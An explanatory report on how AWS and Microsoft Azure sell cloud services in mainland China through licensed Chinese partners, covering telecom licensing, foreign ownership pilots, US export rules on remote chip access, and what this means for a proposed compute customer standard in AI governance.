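# Foreign cloud providers in China through licensed local partners

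## Cloud regions, local partners and customer rules

Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services, meaning computing power and storage rented over a network, directly in most large economies but through Chinese companies in mainland China. These companies hold the necessary telecom licences, run the data centres using the American firms' technology, and sign the customers. Beijing Sinnet Technology (Sinnet) and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) do this for Amazon Web Services (AWS), and 21Vianet does it for Microsoft's Azure.

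For most customers this arrangement is a procurement detail, but it matters more to people who work on AI governance. Some of them want every seller of large amounts of computing power to know who its customers are and record what they use. When one company supplies the technology and another signs the customer, it is not obvious which of them such a rule would bind as "the cloud provider", or which would hold the records.

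### Renting computing power

A cloud customer opens an account, picks machines from a catalogue and uses them remotely, often within minutes, while the machines stay in the provider's building. The bill depends on which machines the customer used and for how long. For AI work, the important machines contain accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that do the many parallel calculations needed to train or run a model. A developer that wants a thousand accelerators for only a few months has little reason to buy them along with a building, a power supply and a cooling plant.

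Renting also lets a user in one country use a chip in another. This has mattered a good deal in China's case because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. The legal commentary *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy those chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. It also reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest.

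A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a provider offers to customers as a unit. Customers choose a region because it is close to their users or because the law requires them to keep data in a certain country. One account usually opens all of a provider's standard regions, so a company with machines in Frankfurt can start more in Singapore from the same login. Mainland China is an exception, though Hong Kong is not. AWS explains in its guide for new customers that accounts from its global regions do not work in Beijing or Ningxia, that Chinese accounts work only there, and that Amazon's backbone network does not connect the two sides. Beijing and Ningxia are partner-operated regions, meaning groups of data centres in mainland China that a Chinese licence holder runs on a foreign company's platform.

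### Four jobs under one name

The term "cloud provider" covers at least four jobs. In most countries one corporate group does most or all of them, so people rarely need to tell them apart.

The owner of the servers, the accelerators and perhaps the building need not be in charge of the service. White & Case's *Breaking barriers*, a law firm's guide to Chinese data-centre rules, describes one common structure in which a foreign investor owns the property and equipment and leases them to a Chinese company, which holds the licence.

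The platform is the software that lets customers rent servers in a data center. It assigns machines to accounts, meters their use and keeps each customer's work separate. The platform needs constant updates, so whoever supplies it has to keep maintaining it.

Operating the service means keeping the data centres running day to day, dealing with failures, and switching customers on and off. Contracting with the customer is more a legal role than a technical one. The contracting company's name is on the agreement and the invoice, and it has the right to end the contract if the customer breaks the terms.

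In a partner-operated region, different companies do these jobs, an arrangement White & Case call the "commercial cooperation model". The foreign firm licenses its brand and gives technical support, the Chinese licence holder provides the service to end users, and the foreign firm takes its share of the revenue as licence or service fees. AWS similarly says that it gives technology, guidance and expertise to Sinnet and NWCD, which operate the regions and process the bills in yuan. In such an arrangement, the Chinese company is the licensed operator, and the foreign company and its affiliates are the technology supplier.

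That establishes, at least on paper, who does the operating and the contracting, and it mostly establishes who does a third job. It does not establish who owns the accelerators, which AWS leaves out of its guide. It also does not show how much the technology supplier's engineers can see or do inside a running region, and a licence and a brand name are poor evidence of that.

### What a compute customer standard would require

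A compute customer standard would place the same four duties on sellers of computing power in each country that adopted it. The closest model is the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who is behind an account.

The seller first has to identify the customer. This means asking who owns and controls the customer and in which country its ultimate parent has its headquarters, as well as collecting a name and an email address, because anyone can set up a shell company with those two details.

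The seller must then check the answers against evidence such as a company registration or an identity card. Some of this already happens in China. AWS says that Chinese law requires identity checks before anyone uses the Beijing or Ningxia regions, and a company has to supply a valid business licence or equivalent permit, a corporate email address, and the contact person's ID and mobile phone number. These checks establish that the company exists, but it is less clear whether they establish who controls it.

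The third duty is to keep customer records, which consist of account information, identity documents and usage records. Account information is what a customer supplies to open and run an account, such as names, contact details and billing data. Usage records are the operator's logs and bills, which show the services an account used, when, and how much. Customer records do not include customer content, meaning the software and data that a customer stores or processes and the results it computes. A seller can tell from its own bills that an account kept a thousand accelerators busy for three months, without opening any of the customer's files. But bills show little about the purpose of that use, so a large scientific simulation could look much like the training of a language model.

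The last duty is to report certain uses, usually those above some amount of computing, to an authority. Between rival states, the hard part is deciding which authority receives the reports. Reporting to one's own government is a familiar kind of regulation, but a report that reaches the other government is closer to arms-control inspection.

The case for these duties is that few companies can rent out enough accelerators to train an advanced model, which takes a great many in one place or in a few places with fast links between them. A regulator who watches those companies may learn of a large training run while it is under way, rather than afterwards by examining the finished model. Several countries need to impose the same duties, because a customer who dislikes the questions in one country can rent in another.

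The standard would miss developers that own their accelerators, because they don't rent from anyone. A customer could also split an order among several sellers, so that each would see only a modest rental. The duties would still have some use, but they would catch careless and law-abiding customers more reliably than a determined evader with money.

### A one-sided American version

The United States now has a rule with several of these elements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November. It took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies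 from Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule is based on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so it treats a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore as Chinese.

The rule makes data centres and chip exporters investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects the exporter to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to treat that as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead. The control can also apply to chips already in place if a data centre later uses them to serve such customers above the limit.

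Identification, verification and record-keeping therefore all exist in some form, as does a different kind of reporting. For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers to have a higher risk of diversion, BIS exempts chips going to US-headquartered companies from a separate licence requirement if someone files monthly reports. These reports cover the parties, the product and the quantity shipped, but not what a cloud customer did with the chips afterwards.

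An earlier American rule, published in the Federal Register, sets conditions for licensed chip exports to China. Among other things, the company that finally receives the chips must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

These are export controls, meant to limit what Chinese companies can get. Under a compute customer standard, both governments would accept the same duties for their own sellers. China has agreed to no such duties in the November rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule.

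### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have no binding common standard for compute customers. The two governments have started to talk about AI, but the public accounts of those talks up to late November 2026 cover other topics.

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week the two countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent described its agenda in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*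 (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and he mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. He did not list computing power or cloud customers.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times. The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Bessent also discussed computing power in the interview, but as something Washington was restricting on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military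 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "the remote access has been curtailed".

Officials may have discussed cloud computing in private, but an early agreement on it looks unlikely. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident notification at most, not talks on comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

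The incident channel might still matter indirectly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Reporting large uses of computing power would need similar systems, so the incident channel could grow to cover them, though this is only an inference and a rather optimistic one.

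### One customer in two regions

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese AI company rents 1,000 accelerators in the AWS Beijing region for three months to train a model. It later rents another 1,000 in AWS Singapore, also for three months. Each rental comes to roughly 2.2 million accelerator-hours if the machines run continuously.

How American export law affects the case depends on the type of chip. The limit in the November rule equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A thousand H100s in Singapore would exceed it. Based on the chip's published performance, a thousand of the older A100s would come to less than half of it, provided that no other customers in the data centre counted towards the limit. The exemption for US-headquartered companies would not help Amazon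 with the H100s, because it applies only to the separate licence requirement for Singapore and the other four countries. The example assumes that the chips are available in both places and that everyone has any permission the law requires.

To rent accelerators in the Beijing region, the customer opens a Chinese account and shows its business licence. Sinnet operates the region and bills the customer. The platform and brand are Amazon's, and the brand is probably what attracted the customer. The accelerators could belong to Amazon, Sinnet or a third company.

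The company's Chinese account does not work in Singapore, so the company has to open a second one. It deals only with Amazon for this rental, without Sinnet. The Amazon company that signs the agreement may be different from both the one that runs the data centre and the parent in the United States.

The seller in Beijing would naturally be Sinnet, because it operates the service and bills for it, and in Singapore it would be an Amazon company. Whether Amazon also counts as a seller in Beijing depends on which of the four jobs a standard treats as selling.

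## The telecom licence needed to sell cloud services in China

Under Chinese law, only a company with a telecom licence may sell cloud services in Beijing. Cloud companies need one even though they do not run phone networks, because China defines telecommunications very broadly. The basic rules are in the *中华人民共和国电信条例* (Telecommunications Regulations, 2000), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. They cover any use of wired, wireless or optical systems to send or receive voice, text, data, images or other information, which includes renting a server over the internet.

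Article 7 of the regulations, as amended in 2016, forbids running a telecom business without a licence. Article 8 divides telecom business into basic and value-added services. Basic services are the public networks, public data transmission and ordinary voice calls, and a company that offers them must be at least 51% state-owned. Value-added services, which include cloud services, are provided over the public networks. The regulations set no minimum state share for them, though separate rules limit foreign shareholders.

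### How cloud services entered the catalogue

The State Council's telecom regulations have a dated list of services attached. Its nine value-added entries include email, voice mail and a form of fax, but not data centres or cloud services. The regulations let the telecom ministry adjust the list, and in practice the ministry's own catalogue is the one that applies.

Before December 2015, Chinese law did not specifically address cloud services, according to Mondaq's *China looks to tighten the regulation of cloud services*. Well-known foreign providers had already set up operations with local partners. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), China's telecom regulator, then addressed cloud services in its *Classification Catalogue of Telecommunications Services (Version 2015)* (2015), which took effect on 1 March 2016.

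The relevant entry is B11, internet data centre (IDC) services. In the basic form of this service, the operator looks after customers' servers in its machine rooms, or leases servers, storage space and bandwidth to them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) compared the new catalogue with the 2003 version and found that MIIT had added the internet resource collaboration service to B11. MIIT defines this as using equipment in a data centre to provide data storage, and the means to develop, deploy and run internet applications, over a network. Customers can use as much as they need and expand at any time. This almost certainly means cloud services, although the definition does not use the word "cloud".

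MIIT had first planned to give cloud its own category. Under a 2013 draft, companies that rented out machines or development platforms would have needed permits for both IDC services and the new category (Conventus Law, 2016). In the final version, MIIT moved cloud under IDC (WilmerHale, *China Issues Updated Telecommunications Services Catalogue*, 2016), so one licence can cover both.

The catalogue covered some kinds of cloud service more clearly than others. Jo wrote in *China tightens regulatory net for multinational cloud operators* (2016) that it dealt with two parts of the business and left a key area "in the shadows". That area was probably finished software sold over the internet, because the definition fits rented machines and development platforms much better. The gap hardly matters for AI computing, since a customer who rents accelerators is renting machines. The *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引*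 (2025), a Chinese guide to protecting the data of data-centre customers, lists both model training and the scheduling of computing power among IDC services.

MIIT amended the catalogue in June 2019, according to the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun (2023), but B11 remains the IDC category. An IDC licence does not always include cloud services. 陈, 董 and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain that regulators add a note in brackets to the licence if the holder may offer only cloud services, or everything except cloud. A licence without such a note normally covers both cloud and other IDC services.

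### What an applicant must show

A company that operates within one province gets its licence from the provincial communications administration. MIIT issues licences that cover two or more provinces, and it decides all applications from companies with foreign investors.

MIIT's 2017 licensing measures, the *电信业务经营许可管理办法*, set out the detailed conditions, most of which are routine. The applicant must be a lawfully formed company with suitable funds, staff, premises and facilities, a technical plan, and the reputation or ability to serve customers over the long term. It needs registered capital of at least 1 million yuan to operate in a single province, or 10 million yuan to operate in a wider area. Neither the company nor its main investors and managers may be on MIIT's blacklist of telecom businesses. The application must include the company's ownership structure, a business plan, its security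 measures and a signed promise to operate lawfully.

Officials have 60 days to decide after receiving a complete application. They may visit the site and, according to White & Case, do visit data centres to inspect the facilities and equipment. The applicant can own or lease the property, but its switching and routing equipment must have a separate network access licence.

The capital requirement of ten million yuan will not stop a large cloud company, because a data centre full of accelerators costs far more. Restrictions on who the shareholders can be are a bigger obstacle for a foreign company.

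The licence lists the company, its legal representative, the services it may offer and the area it may serve, and MIIT can attach special conditions. The licence lasts five years, and the holder must apply for renewal at least 90 days before it expires. The holder must display the licence number prominently, for example on its website, which makes the legally responsible company fairly easy to find.

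### The customer's website licence

The IDC licence is easy to confuse with the internet content provider (ICP) permit. The company that runs the data centre needs an IDC licence, while anyone who offers information to the public online, often the customer in a cloud region, needs an ICP licence or filing.

The *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures* require a licence for commercial online information services, such as those that users pay for, but only a filing with the authorities for non-commercial ones. MIIT's catalogue lists information services as category B25, in the second of two groups of value-added services. According to a Mondaq commentary, MIIT would probably set lower entry and security requirements for that group than for the first, which includes data centres.

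A Chinese AI company that rents 1,000 accelerators from Sinnet in Beijing to train a model would probably not need an ICP licence for the training, because training does not provide information to the public. If the company then opened a paid chatbot website on the same machines, it would need its own ICP licence. Sinnet would need its IDC licence in both cases.

Article 24 of the 2017 measures links the two systems. A value-added operator that provides internet access must check each customer's real identity, and it may not connect a customer who lacks the required ICP licence or filing. This helps regulators find out who runs a website, but is much less useful for finding out who trains models, because a developer can use a great deal of computing power for months without publishing anything.

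### The ban on lending a licence

Article 19 of the 2017 measures forbids anyone to transfer a licence "in any way", so a company that meets the conditions cannot hand its licence to one that does not. Under the State Council's regulations, an offender loses the income from the transfer and pays a fine of three to five times that amount. If that income was less than 10,000 yuan, the fine is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

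A company may share its licence only with a subsidiary in which it owns at least 51%, directly or indirectly. If MIIT approves, the licence holder may authorise the subsidiary to run the licensed business, and MIIT adds the subsidiary's name to the licence. Amazon and Microsoft cannot use this arrangement because neither is a subsidiary of its Chinese partner.

On 17 January 2017, MIIT also issued a nationwide order against disorder further down the market. China Justice Observer's *Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market (2017)* lists the order as still valid. The licensing measures that took effect that September specifically ban subletting. A value-added operator that provides internet access must rent its telecom services and resources from a licensed basic carrier, and may not sublet them to another access provider. Without such a ban, a regulator who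 traced a website to its access provider might find only the last of several middlemen.

These rules leave open when cooperation between two companies becomes the transfer of a licence. If a foreign company designed the service, set the prices and ran the machines, while its Chinese partner only put its name on the invoices, that would look very much like a borrowed licence. But a Chinese company that merely buys foreign software is not lending out its licence. A partner-operated region falls between these two cases, and the phrase "in any way" is too vague to show where the limit lies.

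### The 2016 draft on cloud partnerships

In late November 2016, MIIT published a draft notice meant to set more specific rules for the cloud market, with public comments due by 24 December. *How China's Draft Regulations Will Control Cloud Services* (Stratford, Chen and Luo, 2016) traces the draft to the new catalogue, which had brought cloud under the licensing system. The catalogue gave little guidance on what regulators would expect of a cloud company. According to *Clearer skies for foreign cloud services in China* (China Law & Practice, 2016), MIIT wanted to clarify which services counted as cloud, which licences they needed, and how far foreign companies could take part.

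Under the draft, according to the law firm Hunton, foreign investors who wanted to operate cloud services in China would have to set up a foreign-invested telecom company and obtain a value-added telecom licence. A cloud operator also could not lease or transfer its licence in any way to those it cooperated with on technology.

The second provision repeats the general ban but applies it explicitly to technical partners, so MIIT clearly had arrangements like Amazon's and Microsoft's in mind. It also implies that a licensed operator may have such partners. The ministry wanted to stop the foreign company from using the Chinese company's licence as its own, and it could do that without banning the cooperation altogether.

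It is unclear whether MIIT ever issued the notice in final form. The draft is good evidence of what worried the ministry in 2016, but not reliable evidence of a rule that binds Sinnet or 21Vianet today. The general ban on transfers does not depend on the notice.

*Draft legislation to affect China cloud services market access* (McGinty, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports that MIIT's stated aims were to improve the environment of the cloud market and regulate business activity in it. The minister, Miao Wei, made a broader case in an October 2017 newspaper article, summarised in *关注CDN及云计算 推动信息通信业加快转型* (Andrew, 2017). He argued that several measures, including the addition of cloud to the catalogue, the Cybersecurity Law and rules on personal information, had strengthened the management of internet resources, website filings and users' data.

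China Law & Practice called the whole framework "complex and restrictive" and reported that global companies found the Chinese cloud market particularly hard to enter. Earlier, when the catalogue came out, WilmerHale found it unclear how much more foreign investors would be able to do.

China's user-protection argument explains why the seller needs a licence better than it explains why the seller should have Chinese owners. A regulator who wants to protect users needs a company inside the country that it can inspect and fine, and a foreign cloud company with only a technical contract would be a poor substitute. But MIIT could inspect and fine a Chinese subsidiary of Amazon just as well. MIIT now takes applications from wholly foreign-owned companies in the pilot areas, so it seems to have since accepted some of this reasoning.

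Article 65 of the older regulations also forbids telecom operators and their staff from giving others, including a foreign technology supplier, the content that users transmit, unless they have authority to do so. The article does not mention usage records.

### Losing the licence

Under the State Council's regulations, the authority that issued a licence can revoke it for serious offences, including spreading banned content, attacking networks and running international telecom services without permission. Under the 2017 measures, regulators can also withdraw a licence they gave to an unqualified applicant, and they must cancel one that expires without renewal.

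A company whose licence is revoked goes straight onto MIIT's blacklist, along with its main managers, for at least three years. It cannot qualify for a new licence while it is on the list.

If Sinnet lost its licence, it could no longer lawfully sell cloud services in the Beijing region. Amazon could not take over the customers itself, because it would have no licence either. China's basic carriers may not supply telecom resources or network access to an unlicensed telecom business, so a company that kept operating without a licence would also risk losing its connections.

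If a company operates without a licence, the authorities confiscate its unlawful income and also fine it three to five times that amount. If it earned less than 50,000 yuan, or nothing, the fine is 100,000 to 1 million yuan.

Amazon's practical option would be to find another Chinese partner. A partner that already held the right licence might take over fairly quickly, but one without it would have to apply first. An operator that chooses to leave the business must follow a slower procedure. It must show regulators a workable plan for its customers, and the regulators then give 30 days' public notice of the proposed closure before deciding whether to approve it.

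All this gives the licensed operator a strong position in negotiations with its technology supplier, which cannot reach customers in the region without a licensed partner. But the operator also depends on the supplier. If it lost access to the platform, it would still have a licence and machine rooms but no cloud service to sell, at least for a while.

### Who controls the technology

Only companies holding an IDC licence that includes cloud may lawfully sell cloud services in China, so a compute customer standard could place its duties on each of them. Regulators already know who these companies are and can fine them or close them down.

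An applicant for the licence has to present a technical plan and show that it has the equipment and technology to run a data centre, but no condition requires it to have written the platform's software. The 2017 measures require licence holders to have dedicated security staff and technical safeguards. Sinnet is therefore responsible for the security of its service, but this duty alone does not give its engineers the ability to examine or change Amazon's code.

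The *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引* treats this kind of uncertainty as a risk throughout the data-centre business. Operators, customers and outside suppliers may all handle customer data, and the guide warns that they have not always made clear who is responsible for protecting it. An inspector would have to check the contracts and system permissions to find out whose engineers can open the usage logs or shut down an account.

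## Foreign ownership limits and the pilot areas that lift them

Amazon could meet every other condition for an IDC licence and still be ineligible because it is foreign. China keeps a "negative list" of industries in which foreign investors face special limits, and treats foreign and Chinese investors alike in all other industries. Telecoms come under item 11 of *Special Administrative Measures (Negative List) for Foreign Investment Access (2024 Edition)* (2024), which the Beijing municipal government publishes in English.

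Item 11 caps foreign ownership of companies that provide value-added services at 50%, with exceptions for e-commerce, call centres and a couple of messaging and conferencing services. It also restricts foreign investors to services that China opened under its World Trade Organization (WTO) commitments. This condition did more than the cap to keep foreign companies out of cloud, because in most cases it barred them from owning any part of a data-centre business.

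Officials must reject applications that don't meet the list's restrictions. The State Council can exempt a particular investment, and terms more favorable to investors in a trade agreement or a free-trade zone override the list.

### Why IDC was closed even below the cap

When China joined the WTO in 2001, its *Schedule of Specific Commitments on Services* at first allowed foreign investors to own up to 30% of a value-added telecom company, and only in Shanghai, Guangzhou and Beijing. The limit rose to 49% within a year, when China added 14 more cities, and to 50% nationwide within two years.

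These terms applied to seven listed services, including email, voice mail and database searches, but not data centres. The closest listed service was online information and data processing, which MIIT's catalogue puts in a different category from internet data centre (IDC) services.

Foreign governments could use another part of the schedule to argue for access. Under computer services, China promised no market-access limits on "time-sharing services" sold by a foreign-owned company in China. Time-sharing was the old practice of renting time on someone else's computer, and renting accelerators by the hour is fairly similar. But China licenses cloud as a telecom service, and MIIT counts only four of the ten value-added telecom categories as WTO commitments.

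In practice, a company with any foreign shareholder generally could not get an IDC licence before the pilot, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits for Data Center*. The firm lists two exceptions. Investors from Hong Kong and Macao could own up to half of an IDC company if they qualified under those territories' trade arrangements with the mainland. Foreign investors could also fully own a data-centre company in Hainan, an island province that China is turning into a free-trade port. That company could sell only to users in Hainan or outside China.

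China was meanwhile opening other telecom services. MIIT's account of the pilot's launch traces the process from a 2013 trial in Shanghai's free-trade zone to 2019, when the ministry lifted the caps on call centres and several other services nationwide. In 2022 the State Council removed the references to Sino-foreign joint ventures from its rules on foreign-invested telecom companies, according to China Justice Observer's *China eases restrictions for foreign invested telecommunications enterprises*. The general rules no longer assumed a Chinese co-owner, but IDC stayed closed to most foreign investors for another two years.

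### Joint ventures, contracts and technology licences

A foreign company that wanted to earn money from Chinese cloud customers could try joint ownership, control by contract or a technology licence. In all three arrangements, a Chinese-registered company holds the telecom licence, but they differ in who controls that company.

In a joint venture, the foreign investor and a Chinese partner both own shares in the company that holds the licence. Voting power normally follows the shares, so the foreign side has at most an equal say and often less. Simmons & Simmons' *China's Telecom Evolution* (2025) mentions that two equal owners can deadlock. For IDC, only qualified Hong Kong and Macao investors could use this route, so it was of little use to an American cloud company.

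Control by contract usually uses a variable interest entity (VIE), the accounting term for a company that someone controls by means other than a majority of its voting shares. Chinese shareholders own the company that holds the licence. The foreign investor owns a second company, which signs contracts with the first one and its shareholders. These contracts typically give the second company the first company's profits and its shareholders' votes, and often an option to buy their shares if the law ever allows it.

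The foreign investor therefore runs the business without owning the licence holder, as long as everyone honours the contracts. If the Chinese shareholders don't, the investor has to ask a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to get round a Chinese ownership limit. Simmons & Simmons list avoiding these legal risks as one advantage of full ownership. VIEs remained relevant after the 2022 reform. The law firm Guantao, in *新版《外商投资电信企业管理规定》自5月1日起正式施行*, thought some companies planning to list abroad might still need one if regulators kept strict requirements for foreign investors.

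Amazon and Microsoft use technology licensing, in which the Chinese operator holds the telecom licence and runs the business, and the foreign company needs no shares in it. Without a shareholder vote, the foreign company can influence the operator only through its contract and its platform. This arrangement is easier to reconcile with the ban on lending a licence than a VIE is, because the foreign company does not have to control the operator. A sufficiently one-sided contract could still come close to giving it control.

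### The April 2024 circular

In April 2024 MIIT issued a circular that offered foreign companies a way to own the licensed business themselves. The *Investment Policy Monitor*, a database run by the UN trade body UNCTAD, dates the circular to 8 April, and MIIT published it on 10 April.

The circular removes the limit on foreign shareholdings in IDC services, content distribution networks (which store copies of web pages and video close to users), internet access, and online data and transaction processing. It also lifts the limit for two kinds of information service: platforms that publish or deliver information, and services that protect or process it. It excludes online news, publishing, audio-visual services and internet culture businesses.

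The circular does not mention cloud by name, but MIIT confirmed at the launch that the pilot covers the internet resource collaboration service, the category it uses for cloud. MIIT also said that China had never before opened this service to outside capital other than from Hong Kong and Macao.

The pilot areas are the Beijing municipality, Hainan province, Shenzhen, and Shanghai's Pudong New Area and Lin-gang Special Area. Ningxia, where NWCD runs the other AWS region, is not one of them.

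A company must register and keep its equipment, owned or rented, in the same pilot area. In its explanation of the circular, MIIT said this would make supervision easier and noted that the free-trade zones already had much the same rule. The company can still sell most services to customers anywhere in mainland China, but it can provide internet access only within its own pilot area and through a basic carrier's equipment.

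With approval, a wholly Amazon-owned company in Beijing could rent 1,000 accelerators there to a developer in Guangzhou. The distance would matter little for training a model. But the company could not add machines in Ningxia, or even in Shanghai, which has its own pilot areas. Amazon would presumably have to set up a second company in Shanghai to do that.

Under the circular, each local government first had to submit a plan, and MIIT had to check whether the area could supervise security before approving it. Foreign-owned companies could then apply to MIIT for individual pilot approvals. Once approved, they would follow the same rules as Chinese companies.

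MIIT also kept the power to reduce the list of services open in a pilot area if the area has frequent violations, concentrated risks or weak security supervision. In serious cases, it can end the area's pilot early. Morrison Foerster had not seen such explicit wording in earlier market openings and thought it might reflect reservations within MIIT. The clause is a risk for a company about to spend heavily on data centres, though MIIT may have needed it to get the pilot accepted.

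### From 13 approvals to 166

MIIT launched the pilot in all four places on 23 October 2024. *Foreign access to value-added telecom services expanded* (Cheng, 2024) lists Tesla among the first companies to take part. Shanghai opened its two areas to foreign-owned operators on 25 November (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai pioneers telecom access for foreign-funded enterprises*, 2024).

The first 13 approvals came on 28 February 2025, about four months after the pilot launched. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China expands foreign investment in telecom sector with pilot program in Shanghai* (2025) lists four of the companies in Beijing, four in Shanghai, three in Shenzhen and two in Hainan. The Shanghai companies planned to work on digital healthcare, financial technology and human-resources services, so they do not appear to be cloud providers.

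Beijing had ten approved companies by July 2025, or 40% of the national total, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Ten Foreign-funded Enterprises Approved for Value-added Telecommunications Services Pilot* (2025). That implies about 25 nationwide. On 3 June 2026, MIIT announced that it had approved 166 foreign-invested companies since the first batch, according to Xinhua's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026).

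MIIT did not break the figure of 166 down by service, so it can't be read as the number of foreign cloud companies that have entered China. The announcement lists IDC, internet access and information services together, and a company could hold an approval for just one of them. The 2025 Beijing report lists internet access, online data processing and transaction processing as examples, but not IDC. The number of IDC approvals is therefore unknown, and the number that include cloud could be smaller still.

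The English report also overstates what the companies may do. It says they can provide the services, including internet access, throughout China, but the circular confines internet access to the pilot area. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *166家外资企业获增值电信业务经营试点批复* (2026), says only that the companies may provide the services in accordance with the law. *MIIT Released an Update on the Progress of the VATs Opening-Up Pilot*, a notice from the American technology industry body USITO, describes the approvals as subject to geographic, operational and regulatory requirements.

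Most foreign telecom companies in China entered by routes other than the pilot. MIIT counted 2,343 at the end of 2024 and more than 3,100 in June 2026. Even if every pilot approval had created a new company, the pilot would account for less than a quarter of that increase.

Many of the approved companies may want a licence mainly for their own operations, rather than to rent accelerators to Chinese AI developers. *China courts foreign firms with telecoms opening as US tightens curbs* (Jiang, 2026) quotes Yang Guang, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia. He expected little effect on the domestic market, where competition was already fierce, but thought companies such as Siemens and Airbus could use their own data centres and private network access to support their main business in China.

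### Later extensions, and Amazon and Microsoft

The June 2026 announcement still listed the same four places. That April, a commerce ministry spokesman had promised to widen the telecom pilot gradually, but he named no new areas in the remarks carried by Confirmado's *China ampliará apertura en sectores de telecomunicaciones, biotecnología y salud*. Under the circular, MIIT must announce any expansion separately. There is no evidence here of an expansion up to June 2026, though one may have followed since.

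There is also no evidence that an Amazon or Microsoft affiliate holds a pilot approval. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approving 13 foreign-invested firms* names subsidiaries of HSBC, Airbus, Siemens and Deutsche Telekom among the first 13 approved firms, and Simmons & Simmons names units of the same four groups. Neither source gives the full list, and both predate the other 153 approvals, so the absence of Amazon and Microsoft from them is only weak evidence that neither company has an approval.

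Amazon would at least be eligible for full ownership in Beijing. Simmons & Simmons use AWS as their example of a cloud provider that works through local partners and could now operate independently in the pilot areas. The firm favors doing so mostly because a sole owner makes its own decisions and keeps the revenue. Full ownership would also make the Amazon company the obvious seller under a compute customer standard.

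### Why a firm might keep its partner

A foreign company allowed full ownership may still prefer to keep its local partner. Under the pilot, AWS could replace its partner in Beijing but not in Ningxia. It would then have to run one region through its own company and the other through NWCD, losing some of the simplicity that makes full ownership attractive.

Moving existing customers would also be difficult. Their contracts are with the licensed operator, which cannot transfer its licence, so a new Amazon company would need its own approval and then new agreements with those customers. It would also need to own the data centres or have the right to use them, and a partner that stood to lose the business would have little reason to keep the price low.

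A wholly owned company would also have to handle inspections, customers' website permits and security duties itself, without a local partner's experience. An American parent might prefer to keep some distance from those duties, particularly when relations between the two governments are poor.

The commercial reward is uncertain too. Simmons & Simmons warn of fierce competition from Huawei, Alibaba's cloud business and Tencent, and of the cost of complying with Chinese rules on cybersecurity and sending data abroad. A company that supplies technology to a local partner can collect fees while the partner carries part of the risk.

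These reasons are inferences from the rules and the market, and Amazon and Microsoft may weigh them differently. The risk of early termination probably matters most for a company that has to build or buy data centres. If MIIT ended the pilot in Beijing, the circular would require the local government to arrange for companies there to move or disconnect their existing customers. A foreign owner might then need a Chinese partner again.

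## AWS in Beijing and Ningxia: what Sinnet, NWCD and Amazon each do

Until August 2016, Amazon itself sold part of its cloud service in Beijing. It then handed the customer contracts to Sinnet, and in November 2017 it agreed to sell Sinnet the servers as well. A month later, a second region opened in Ningxia, operated by NWCD. Amazon kept the software and the brand throughout.

### Before August 2016

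AWS entered China in 2013. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the governments of Beijing and Ningxia and with Cloud Valley, a technology campus outside Beijing. Stotler's *AWS Announces Major Agreement to Build Cloud Computing Infrastructure and Services* describes the plan as a "shop ahead and the factory behind" model, with Beijing as the shop. Ningxia, in the northwest, was presumably the factory.

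In those years, Sinnet mainly supplied data centres. Amazon Web Services (2016) told customers that Sinnet had provided and billed for data-centre services, while AWS had provided and billed for "IT and software services". A customer could therefore see charges from both companies for the same item on one bill.

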